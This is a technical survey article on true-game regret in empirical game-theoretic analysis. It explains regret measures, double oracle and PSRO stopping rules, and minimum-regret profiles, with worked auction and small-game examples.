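# True-game regret in empirical game analysis: measuring distance from equilibrium when only some strategies are modelled

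## Empirical games, restricted strategy sets and the definition of regret

Game theory studies situations in which one participant's best choice depends on what the others do, such as auctions, poker games and price competition between firms. The classical approach is to describe the situation as a table or a tree of moves and then work out how rational players would behave. Nobody can do this for most markets and many computer games, because there are too many strategies and the rules interact in ways that no formula captures. Analysts can often simulate the situation instead. Using a program that plays it out, they pick a handful of strategies, run them against each other many times and enter the average payoffs in a table. That table is an empirical game, and researchers call the practice of building and solving such tables empirical game-theoretic analysis.

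The table is small enough to solve, but its solution only rules out gains from switching to other strategies in the table. Players in the true game can also choose strategies that the table omits. True-game regret measures how much a player could gain by switching to one of them.

### Games and equilibria

In normal form, a game has a finite set of players, a set of strategies Sᵢ for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ that gives player i's payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy specifies what the player will do in every situation they might face. In poker, this means an action for every hand and every sequence of bets, so Sᵢ can be extremely large even when the rules are simple.

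Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the plans in Sᵢ, and a pure strategy plays one plan with certainty. Players compare strategies by expected payoff, the average over all the random draws. A profile σ contains one strategy, mixed or pure, for each player, and σ₋ᵢ contains everyone's strategies except player i's. A best response to σ₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected payoff against it. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone.

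*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses the textbook example of two people choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to the same one, the person who prefers that composer gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. Suppose instead that each tosses a fair coin. Each then expects ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25, but either could expect 1.5 by going to the concert they prefer while the other still tosses a coin. Coin-tossing is therefore not an equilibrium, because a player can gain 0.25 by deviating. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so coin-tossing is a 0.25-equilibrium.

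### From a simulator to a payoff table

The running example in the survey by Wellman and colleagues is an auction that is easy to describe but hard to solve. Three bidders compete for three goods, which the auctioneer sells one after another. In each round they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the good and pays that bid. Bidders know what each bundle of goods is worth to them but have only probabilistic information about the other bidders' valuations. A full strategy is a function that maps a bidder's valuations and observations so far to the next bid, and there are infinitely many such functions.

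Wellman and colleagues consider one family of simple bidding rules. Before each round, the bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, assuming no later wins. The bidder then bids that amount multiplied by a fixed shading factor. With a factor of 0.3, the bidder bids 15 for a good that would add 50. Their model allows only the factors 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

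The full strategy set S contains every strategy open to the players, and the restricted strategy set X contains only the three shading rules. The restricted game limits the players to X and uses their exact expected payoffs. The empirical game has the same strategies, but its payoffs are estimates from simulation. Since the three bidders are interchangeable, the 27 combinations of shading factors reduce to ten distinct profiles, and Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each. The whole empirical game fits in a small table of one bidder's average payoffs, with that bidder's factor in the rows and the other two bidders' pair of factors in the columns.

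| Own factor | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns about 51.5. A bidder who moved alone to 0.5 would earn 44.2, and one who moved alone to 0.7 would earn 28.9. No bidder gains by moving alone, so the profile is an equilibrium of the empirical game. It is the only one in pure strategies, because the factor 0.7 is worse than the alternatives in every column and, once 0.7 is removed, 0.3 beats 0.5 in every remaining column.

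The practical reason for keeping X small is that tables like this grow quickly. A fourth shading factor would double the number of distinct profiles to twenty, and a game with n players who are not interchangeable and k strategies each has kⁿ profiles to simulate.

The earliest explicit example of the method that Michael Wellman and colleagues could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh simulated agents bidding for a place in a supply chain and looked for approximate equilibria among the bidding rules he tried. He then joined a group at IBM, and their joint 2002 paper made the general case for the method, using pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three hand-written strategies. Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the method over the next two decades. They did much of that work on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market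 games in which research teams entered their own trading programs.

In most early work, people wrote the strategies. The large change came when *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts from a table with a single random strategy per player. A rule called the solver selects a profile from the table, reinforcement learning trains a new strategy for each player to do well against that profile, and the new strategies are added to the table for the next round. Double oracle, an older method, does the same with exact best responses and always selects a Nash equilibrium. In both methods X keeps growing, and the rule for when to stop is usually based on regret.

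### Regret at a profile

The regret of player i at a profile σ is the largest deviation gain open to that player:

εᵢ(σ) = max over sᵢ in Sᵢ of [ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Calculating a player's regret requires checking only pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its pure strategies' payoffs and cannot exceed the best of them. The regret of the profile is the maximum over players, ε(σ) = maxᵢ εᵢ(σ). This is the smallest ε for which σ is an ε-equilibrium, and it is zero exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

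Other ways of combining the players' gains can give quite different results. In the auction profile where one bidder uses 0.3 and two use 0.7, suppose only the three factors in the table are allowed. The bidder on 0.3 earns 28.0 and could earn 29.9 by moving to 0.5, a gain of 1.9. Each bidder on 0.7 earns 25.6 and could earn 39.8 by moving to 0.3, a gain of 14.2. The largest gain is 14.2, the sum is 30.3 and the average is 10.1.

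Wellman and colleagues take the largest of the players' regrets. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, take the sum, and remark in a footnote that both are relevant measures of distance from equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues report the sum as NashConv, a name now in common use. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, call the maximum the more standard choice in game theory, since it matches the definition of an ε-equilibrium directly. No player's regret is negative, so in an n-player game the sum is at least as large as the maximum and at most n times as large. Each measure therefore only bounds the other. In a three-player game with a NashConv of 0.3, the largest regret could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

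The sum is easier to minimise than the maximum, which is one reason to work with it even when the maximum is what matters. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, adjusted strategies step by step in three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with one round of betting, played here with a five-card deck. Descending on the sum left a largest gain of 0.0016, while descending on the largest gain itself left 0.0236, nearly fifteen times as large, because the player with the largest gain changes abruptly and the local slope is then a poor guide.

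### The several meanings of "exploitability"

Many papers report exploitability instead of regret, and readers have to check the formula in each one. The term originally described a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses. Such a game has a value, the highest payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below what perfect play guarantees.

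Rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth one point, shows how exploitability relates to regret. The game's value is zero. Suppose the first player always plays rock and the second always plays paper. Each strategy falls one point short of the game's value against its worst opponent, so each has an exploitability of 1. The rock player could gain 2 by switching to scissors, while the paper player could gain nothing by switching. The shortfalls and the gains both total 2, but the largest shortfall is 1 and the largest gain is 2. The totals always agree in a two-player zero-sum game, because the game's value cancels when the two shortfalls are added. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses this cancellation to compute the combined exploitability without knowing the game's value.

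Papers define exploitability differently. Lanctot and colleagues use it as the name for NashConv in two-player games, and Bighashdel and colleagues do the same but only for zero-sum games. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games and algorithms, divides NashConv by the number of players, so the same profile in a two-player game scores half as much. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also averages over players. Ganzfried uses the word for the largest gain any player can make by deviating, in a game with any number of players, and points out that the traditional definition covers only two-player zero-sum games. All of these definitions are valid, but a reader comparing curves from different papers can easily mistake a factor of two for progress. A footnote in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) warns of this. *Multi-agent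 Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce published results, uses a single definition because the original papers had used both the total and the average.

Differences in units also make regrets easy to misread. That reproduction report also found poker results given in milliblinds per hand, or thousandths of the big blind, the larger forced bet. Regret is an amount of payoff, so multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies regret by ten without changing the strategic situation. A regret of 1 would be about 2% of what a bidder earns when everyone shades at 0.3, but it is a third of the best possible outcome in the concert game. Reporting a regret of 0.05 is close to meaningless without the typical payoff or the range of payoffs next to it. Using either the maximum or the sum also assumes that the players' payoffs are in comparable units. That assumption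 is harmless when all payoffs are in points, but less so when one player's payoff is profit and another's is, say, response time.

### Regret over time in online learning

Researchers who study repeated decisions use "regret" for something else, and the two uses meet in the same papers. Suppose the players go through T rounds, with profile σᵗ in round t. In the sense of *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), player i's accumulated regret for an action a is the extra payoff that playing a in every round would have brought:

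Rᵢ(a) = sum over t of [ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(σᵗ) ]

The largest of these totals, usually divided by T, is the player's external regret. Unlike the regret of a single profile, it describes a history of play.

External regret over a sequence of play can be zero even when every profile played is far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other when their two coins show the same face and loses a point when they differ. If play cycles through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads, each player breaks even over a full cycle. Each would also have broken even by always showing heads or always showing tails, so both have zero external regret. Yet in every round the loser could have gained 2 by switching. The players' average strategies, half heads and half tails each, form an equilibrium, but none of the profiles they played is one.

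This link between low regret over time and an average near equilibrium makes the online notion useful for solving games. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) used it to develop counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind much of the later progress in computer poker. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* states the theorem that if both players of a two-player zero-sum game have average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. In the sum of the two average regrets, the players' actual earnings cancel because one side's winnings are the other side's losses. This leaves the sum of the most each player could earn against the other's average strategy, which in a zero-sum game is the NashConv of the average profile. NashConv is therefore at most 2ε, so neither player can gain more than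 2ε by deviating.

The cancellation and the conclusion that depends on it both fail when the game is not zero-sum. According to the course notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021), low external regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition on the joint record of play, requiring only that no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. So with more than two players, or with partly shared interests, a learning algorithm's low cumulative regret is not by itself evidence that its average profile has low regret in the sense that matters for empirical games.

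### Empirical, restricted-game and true-game regret

The formula for regret does not specify where the payoffs come from or which deviations the maximum is taken over. Different choices of these give three quantities.

| Quantity | Payoffs | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical regret | estimated from simulation | strategies in X |
| Restricted-game regret | exact | strategies in X |
| True-game regret | exact | all strategies in S |

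The true game, written Γ, is the game that the simulator defines when players may use any strategy in S and payoffs are exact expectations. Wang and colleagues use the term this way. Wellman and colleagues call the game with all strategies the "base game" and use "true game" for the restricted game without sampling error, so the terms have to be converted when comparing figures from the two papers.

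Empirical regret and restricted-game regret differ only because of sampling error, which can raise or lower the estimate and shrinks with more simulation. A small example from Wellman and colleagues has two bidders, two goods and the factors 0.3 and 0.7, and can be worked out exactly. They simulated each profile only 20 times and solved the resulting table. The solution, which uses 0.3 with probability 0.35, has zero empirical regret because it is an equilibrium of that table. With exact payoffs, its regret is 0.01. They call this "true-game regret", in keeping with their vocabulary, but it is a restricted-game regret because the bidders could still choose only between 0.3 and 0.7.

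The gap between restricted-game regret and true-game regret comes from omitted deviations, so more simulation of the strategies in X will not close it. For a profile built from X, restricted-game regret never exceeds true-game regret, because true-game regret is a maximum over the omitted strategies as well as those in X.

Restricted-game regret can stay at zero while true-game regret rises, as in a four-strategy game that Wellman and colleagues take from earlier work by Patrick Jordan and others. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 4. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 give payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 gives 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself. When X contains only strategy 1, both players use it and restricted-game regret is zero, but a player free to choose strategy 4 would gain 3. When X also includes strategy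 2, both players switch to it. Restricted-game regret is still zero, but the gain from strategy 4 is now 4. With strategy 3 added, both players switch again, restricted-game regret remains zero, and the gain rises to 5. True-game regret falls to zero only when X includes strategy 4. The payoffs are exact, so none of this is due to sampling error.

An equilibrium of an empirical game has zero empirical regret by construction. Checking that the regret is zero can therefore show that the solver worked, but not whether a player could gain by deviating to a strategy outside X.

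In the auction, the profile in which everyone shades at 0.3 has zero empirical regret. Its restricted-game regret is very probably zero as well, since switching to the closest alternative in the table lowers a bidder's payoff by 7.3 and every entry averages 10,000 runs. The table does not measure its true-game regret. Wellman and colleagues later simulated one more factor, 0.4, while showing how to estimate missing entries. A bidder who moves to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.3 earns about 50.5, roughly 1 less than before, so 0.4 does not refute the profile. But they tried nothing below 0.3, the lowest factor in the set, and the payoff curve is nearly flat just above it. The deviator's payoff rises by more than 6 from 0.5 to 0.4, but by only 1 from 0.4 to 0.3. A parabola through those three points peaks near 0.33, about a quarter of a point above 51.5. A curve fitted to three estimates is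 not evidence of a real gain, but the simulations do not rule one out. Shading factors are also only a small part of S. All of these rules ignore the goods still to come, so a bidder who planned ahead, or learned from earlier prices, might do better by an amount that testing more factors would not reveal.

A successful deviation gives a lower bound on true-game regret equal to the gain from deviating, while a failed one rules out only a single candidate. Bighashdel and colleagues make the same point about approximate best responses in general, which can show that regret is high but cannot on their own show that it is low. Showing that it is low requires an exact best response over all of S, or a proof.

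In small games, true-game regret can be calculated exactly, and careful experimenters do this without using the model they trained on. For example, *NashDreamer* (2026) trains its agents partly inside a neural network's imitation of the game. Deviation gains would be easy to estimate there, but the estimates would include the network's errors. The experimenters instead evaluated the agents on the real game. They extracted the agents' strategy at every decision point, then worked back through the full game tree, using the true probability of every chance event, to find each player's best response.

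The "true game" is the game the simulator defines, and Wellman and colleagues stress that a simulation model is still a model. The auction simulator draws bidders' valuations from a distribution that its builders chose, and it gives bidders no way to agree beforehand to keep prices down. If actual bidders value the goods differently or collude, a bidder could still gain a lot in the actual auction by deviating from a profile with zero true-game regret.

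## What theory proves about low regret and stopping rules

An analyst who keeps adding strategies to an empirical game has to decide when to stop. One rule, which Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give as an example, is to stop once the true-game regret of the current solution falls below a chosen threshold. The argument for this rule is short. Let σ be the solution, and let bᵢ be player i's best response to it over the full strategy set S. Suppose that no player's best response gains more than ε. Any other strategy sᵢ in S earns at most what bᵢ earns, so

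uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ≤ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ≤ ε

for every player and every strategy. That makes σ an ε-equilibrium of the true game. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, use the same two inequalities to prove that the output of their algorithm is correct.

This argument does not use the restricted set X. The conclusion holds even if X leaves out almost every strategy and the payoffs the solver used to find σ are badly wrong, provided that the search for best responses covered all of S and that the gains are exact.

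Checking a profile also takes far fewer payoffs than solving a game. Wellman and colleagues point out that it requires only the payoffs of the profile itself and of the profiles reached when one player switches strategy. If three bidders can each choose among 100 shading factors, the full payoff table has a million entries (ignoring symmetry), but a pure profile has only 297 deviations to check. Mixed profiles require more payoffs, because each deviation must be evaluated against every combination of strategies the opponents might play.

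### Double oracle

The regret rule makes it safe to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the analyst will ever reach a profile that passes. For that, the procedure that adds strategies matters. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced double oracle in 2003 for a robot that has to cross a mapped room while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot has far too many possible paths to list. But for any given mixture of sensor placements, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best one. Double oracle relies on such searches and works as follows:

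1. Give each player at least one starting strategy.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, find a best response over S to the other players' equilibrium strategies.
4. If no best response gains more than ε, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to X and go back to step 2.

In a finite game this procedure must stop, even with ε set to zero. The profile from step 2 is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no strategy in X gains against it. Any best response that gains must therefore lie outside X, and adding it makes X larger. With two players and one starting strategy each, X can grow at most |S₁| + |S₂| − 2 times. Once no strategy in S gains, the profile is an equilibrium of the true game. Kroupa and Votroubek extend the result to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum. Step 2 is then much harder, because the linear program that solves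 a two-player zero-sum game does not work for general games.

Double oracle took between 14 and 47 rounds on McMahan and colleagues' seven test problems. On one of the larger problems, with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game as a single linear program took almost two and a half hours, partly because the solver ran short of memory.

The worst case is much slower. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, an equal mixture of all three strategies, so double oracle cannot finish until it has added all of them. In *Self-Play PSRO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) extend the game to a ring of six strategies, each of which beats one neighbour and loses to the other. They state that double oracle must add all six, which is slightly too strong because an equal mixture of three alternate strategies is already an equilibrium. The claim is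 correct for rings with an odd number of strategies.

Double oracle can be slow even when the equilibrium is a single pure strategy. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, by Zhang and Sandholm, describes a game in which two players each name a whole number below n. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both name the highest number allowed. But the best response to any lower number is the next one up, so a run that starts at 0 adds 1, then 2, then 3, and takes 1,024 rounds when n = 1,024. Each player's regret is exactly 2 in every round until the last, when it drops to zero, so an analyst watching regret would see no sign of progress before then.

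Zhang and Sandholm also show that a compact set of rules can define a huge game of this kind. If the players build their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits, the number of states is proportional to k, but the algorithm takes about 2ᵏ rounds on average from a random start. This result holds however the algorithm breaks ties, whereas their corresponding results for games written out as trees assume unfavourable tie-breaking.

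Accepting a small positive ε sometimes avoids the problem. In another of their games, a hider writes down a string of k binary digits and a guesser tries to guess it, for a stake of 1. An exact equilibrium needs all 2ᵏ strings. But once both players' sets contain the same t strings, the hider is caught with probability 1/t and would gain only 2/t by using a string outside the set. With a threshold of 0.2, ten strings are enough, however large k is. Regret doesn't fall smoothly, though, because the guesser's regret jumps back to 2 whenever the hider has just added a string that the guesser lacks.

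### A game with three strategies

Wang and colleagues give a symmetric zero-sum game that is small enough to follow by hand. The entries are the row player's winnings.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose double oracle starts with strategy 1 for both players. Each earns 0 and could earn 3 by switching to strategy 3, so the sum-regret is 6. With strategies 1 and 3 in X, both players choose strategy 3 in the only equilibrium, because it beats strategy 1. Each could now gain 2 by switching to strategy 2, so the sum-regret is 4. With all three strategies in X, both players choose strategy 2. Against it, strategy 1 earns −0.1 and strategy 3 earns −2, so neither player gains by switching, the sum-regret is 0, and the run stops.

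In a two-player zero-sum game, the best responses also give lower and upper bounds on the game's value. At the second step, the row player's strategy 3 earns −2 against the column player's best response, so the row player can guarantee at least −2. The column player's strategy 3 holds the row player to at most 2. The value therefore lies between −2 and 2, and in a symmetric zero-sum game it is 0. The gap between the bounds, 4, is also the sum-regret, because the players' current payoffs cancel when their regrets are added.

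McMahan and colleagues track these two bounds and stop when the gap between them is smaller than ε. The gap is the sum of the players' regrets, so this test is stricter than requiring each regret to be below ε. The basic version of their algorithm stops when both best responses are already in X. If the oracle is exact and the solver returns a Nash equilibrium, both regrets are then zero, by the argument above.

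With any other solver, a repeated best response does not prove that regret is low. Suppose X contains strategies 1 and 3, and the solver mixes them equally. Strategy 3 then earns 1.5 and strategy 2 earns 1.05, so the best response is strategy 3, which is already in X. A program that stopped because it had nothing new to add would stop at a sum-regret of 3. In Wang and colleagues' run with this solver, the third round adds no new strategy for this reason, and strategy 2 enters only in the fourth. The analyst could have seen from the gain of 1.5 for each player that the run should continue.

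### Continuous strategies

If the players choose prices, positions or quantities, S is infinite and the counting argument no longer works. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, prove a replacement for two-player zero-sum games with compact strategy sets and payoffs that vary continuously with the players' choices. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. Under these conditions, double oracle stops after finitely many rounds for any ε above zero. With ε equal to zero, it may run forever and its profiles may not converge, but some subsequence always does, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. Kroupa and Votroubek prove the corresponding result for general-sum games with any number of players.

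The proof is by contradiction. If a run never stopped, then by compactness some subsequence of its profiles would converge, along with the best responses the oracle returns to them. Every strategy added to X stays there, and a player gains nothing by deviating to it from any later profile. By continuity, a player at the limiting profile also gains nothing by deviating to any added strategy or any limit of added strategies. The best responses converge to such a limit, so the gain from them must shrink towards zero. Once it falls below ε, the run stops, which contradicts the assumption.

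Both conditions are needed. If the number-naming game had no highest number, double oracle would keep adding higher numbers forever, and each player's regret would stay at 2. The theorems also don't cover the sequential auction in the last section, because its strategies are functions from valuations and past results to bids, and because a payoff can jump when one bid passes another. The regret rule needs neither condition. An auction profile is still an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy in S, but no theorem here guarantees that double oracle will find such a profile.

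Even when both conditions hold, regret can rise for several rounds before it falls. One of Adam and colleagues' test games has two players who choose x and y between −1 and 1, and the first receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y from the second. The game's value is −0.48. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, double oracle goes through these rounds:

| Round | First player's set | Second player's set | Lower bound | Upper bound | Sum-regret |
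|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 1 | −1.83 | −0.22 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0, 0.375, 0.75 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.55 | −0.48 | 0.07 |

After three rounds the solution is worse than the arbitrary starting point, and one round later it is close to an equilibrium.

### The best profile in a restricted set

Regret can rise because the solver selects a profile without accounting for strategies outside X. Another profile over X may well have lower true-game regret. The profile over X with the lowest true-game regret is called the minimum-regret constrained profile (MRCP).

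In the game with three strategies, suppose X consists of strategies 1 and 3, and each player chooses strategy 1 with probability p. Both players then earn 0 on average. A player who deviates could earn 2 − 1.9p with strategy 2 or 3p with strategy 3, while strategy 1 never earns more than 0. The best deviation earns least when the first two payoffs are equal, at p = 20/49, or about 0.41. Each player can then gain about 1.22, for a sum-regret of about 2.45. No asymmetric profile does better, because sum-regret in a zero-sum game is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's mixture, and this p minimises both.

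| Profile over strategies 1 and 3 | Sum-regret in the true game |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the restricted game (always 3) | 4 |
| Equal mixture | 3 |
| MRCP (strategy 1 about 41% of the time) | 2.45 |

The equilibrium does worst of the three because always playing strategy 3 gives strategy 2 its largest possible gain. Mixing in strategy 1 reduces that gain.

The regret of the MRCP never rises as X grows. If the analyst enlarges X to X′, every profile over X is also a profile over X′, and its true-game regret is unchanged because the deviations always range over all of S. The minimum over X′ therefore covers the same profiles and possibly more, so it cannot be higher. The MRCP's regret is zero exactly when X contains all the strategies used in at least one equilibrium of the true game. The argument works for both the sum and the maximum.

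In the four-strategy game of Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman from the last section, the largest gain at the equilibrium was 3, 4, 5 and then 0 as the strategies were added in numerical order. At the MRCP it is 3, 3, 3 and then 0. Against any of the first three strategies, strategy 4 gives a payoff of 2 plus twice the opponent's strategy number. While strategy 4 is missing, let m and m′ be the averages of the strategy numbers the two players choose. The players can gain 2 + 2m′ − m and 2 + 2m − m′ by switching to strategy 4. These gains add up to 4 + m + m′, which is at least 6, so the larger gain is at least 3. It is exactly 3 when both players choose strategy 1, so that profile is the MRCP until strategy 4 is added.

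Double oracle would instead add strategy 4 first, because it is the best response to strategy 1, and stop in the next round. But *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows with a small example that double oracle can have the same problem. A game with three strategies gives the same numbers as that example. The second strategy wins 1 from the first, the third wins 2 from the second, and every other pairing is a draw. If both players start with the first strategy, the sum-regret is 2. After double oracle adds the second, both players switch to it, and the sum-regret rises to 4. In a longer version with nine strategies, the sum-regret rises in every round except the last.

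Their remedy, anytime double oracle, solves a separate game for each player. In the first player's game, that player may mix only strategies in X, while the opponent may use anything in S. The solution is the mixture over X with the best worst-case payoff. The second player's game reverses these roles, and in a zero-sum game the two solutions together form the MRCP. The algorithm then adds a best response to each player's mixture, as double oracle does. Its regret cannot rise from one round to the next, so an analyst who has to stop early has a solution at least as good as any from an earlier round. In the example, both players play the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, and the sum-regret falls from 2 to 4/3.

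When several best responses tie, anytime double oracle must choose one that is not yet in X. In the game with three strategies, the MRCP over strategies 1 and 3 makes strategies 2 and 3 equally good responses. If the oracle returned strategy 3, X would not grow, and the run would stay at a sum-regret of 2.45. McAleer and colleagues mention this weakness and expect it to matter more when a learning algorithm supplies the responses, since new ones may be hard to find.

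The other difficulty is computation, because letting one player use all of S makes each of the two games very large. McAleer and colleagues therefore give a version that approximates the solution by repeatedly adjusting the mixture against new best responses. If it solves each restricted game to within ε, regret can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next. Anytime PSRO approximates further by training a single response with reinforcement learning while the mixture adapts to it. It has no such guarantee, although measured regret usually did not rise in McAleer and colleagues' experiments.

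Finding an MRCP is even harder outside two-player zero-sum games. Wang and colleagues note that the search problem is not convex, so a method that improves the profile step by step can get stuck, and that evaluating each profile requires computing a new best response. They suggest minimising an upper bound on regret instead. The bound assumes that a deviator could see which pure strategies the opponents had drawn and respond to each one separately. Against the equal mixture of strategies 1 and 3, the deviator would win 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5, while the actual regret is 1.5. The analyst can compute the best responses to pure profiles once and reuse them for every evaluation of the bound. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the players' bounds always has its minimum at a pure profile, so Wang and colleagues minimise the largest bound instead.

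### Imperfect oracles and limited budgets

Everything so far assumes that the oracle finds an exact best response, except in the learned version of anytime PSRO. Suppose instead that the oracle's strategy falls short of the best response by at most γ. If that strategy gains g over the current profile, the player's true regret is between g and g + γ. To guarantee a regret of at most ε, the analyst has to continue until g is at most ε − γ. With n players, sum-regret can exceed the sum of their measured gains by up to nγ.

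Sometimes the analyst can calculate γ. Adam and colleagues searched for best responses in their one-dimensional games by trying every point on a grid. In the game with the payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, moving x or y changes the payoff by at most 11 times the distance moved. With grid points 0.01 apart, the true best response is within 0.005 of a grid point, so γ is at most 0.055. A sum-regret of 0.07 measured on that grid would guarantee a true sum-regret of at most 0.18.

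If the analyst doesn't know γ, a small measured gain guarantees nothing. In round 2 of the same game, the equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 1, and the first player receives −1. The second player has no better choice, but the first could earn 0.125 by moving to x = 0.75. Suppose the first player's oracle fails to find this move and returns x = 0. The measured gain is then zero for both players, and the two supposed bounds on the game's value are both −1. A program that relied on these bounds would report an exact equilibrium and a value of −1, although the true value is −0.48 and the first player could gain 1.125. A lower measured gain may therefore come from either a weaker oracle or a better profile. When PSRO stops because reinforcement learning found no improvement, one may still exist.

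Many runs stop instead because they reach a limit on rounds, simulations or computing time. Reaching such a limit is no evidence that regret is low. In the number-naming game, each player's regret would still be 2 after 1,000 rounds, the same as in the first round. If the program adds the last responses and solves the game once more before it stops, it also reports a profile without having computed a best response to it. One more call to the oracle would compute that response.

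With an exact oracle, double oracle computes the regret of every profile it tests, so the analyst can report the profile with the lowest regret instead of the last one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the analyst can also combine strategies from different rounds, because each strategy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. Suppose the run in the table stops after round 3, with a sum-regret of 1.61. The first player's strategy from round 1 guarantees that player at least −1, and the second player's mixture from round 3 holds the first player to at most −0.22. Together they have a sum-regret of 0.78, lower than in any of the three rounds.

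### Bounding a whole strategy set

The oracle that needs the least computation picks the best strategy already in X. Its error can be very large, but in some games the analyst can bound it. A restricted set X is an ε-formation if, whatever mixture over X the other players use, the best strategy in S earns at most ε more than the best strategy in X. True-game regret is then at most restricted-game regret plus ε for every profile over X.

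This bound covers every profile that any solver could select from X, whereas an ordinary regret calculation covers one profile. If ε is zero, every equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the true game.

In the game with three strategies, suppose the opponent mixes strategies 1 and 3 and plays strategy 1 with probability p. Strategy 2 then earns 2 − 4.9p more than strategy 3. This difference is largest when p is zero, where it equals 2, so the pair of strategies 1 and 3 is a 2-formation. In the equilibrium of the restricted game, both players choose strategy 3. Each player's regret is 0 in the restricted game and 2 in the true game, which is the largest gap a 2-formation allows. The equal mixture has the same regret in both games, because the best deviation from it is strategy 3, which is already in X. Strategy 2 alone is a 0-formation, since it is the best response to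 itself.

Adding strategies to a set can make it worse by this measure. In Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman's game, the smallest ε for which X is an ε-formation goes 3, 4, 5, 0 as X grows, the same values as the regret of the equilibrium. Each added strategy gives a player more ways to respond, but it also gives the opponents more ways to play, and strategy 4 does best against the most recent addition.

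Finding the smallest ε still requires a best-response search, because the analyst has to consider every strategy in S against every mixture over X. With two players, this takes one linear program for each strategy outside X, which is manageable for a table with a few hundred rows but not for poker. The problem is harder with more players, because their mixing probabilities multiply together.

### Low regret and distance from equilibrium

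Players can have low regret even when their strategies are far from those of any exact equilibrium. Suppose two firms each earn 100. Either can undercut the other, which raises its own profit by 0.01 and lowers the other's by 50, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to undercut, and each then earns 50.01. But if neither undercuts, a firm can gain at most 0.01 by deviating. That profile is a 0.01-equilibrium, although both firms do the opposite of what they would do in the exact equilibrium and each earns almost twice as much.

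Adam and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, the payoff of any ε-equilibrium is within ε of the game's value. If the first player can gain at most ε by deviating, they must already receive at least the value minus ε, and the same argument for the second player gives the upper limit. The strategies can still be far from equilibrium. If two of a player's strategies earn nearly the same against every opposing strategy, replacing one with the other barely changes the regret, even though the player is now doing something completely different.

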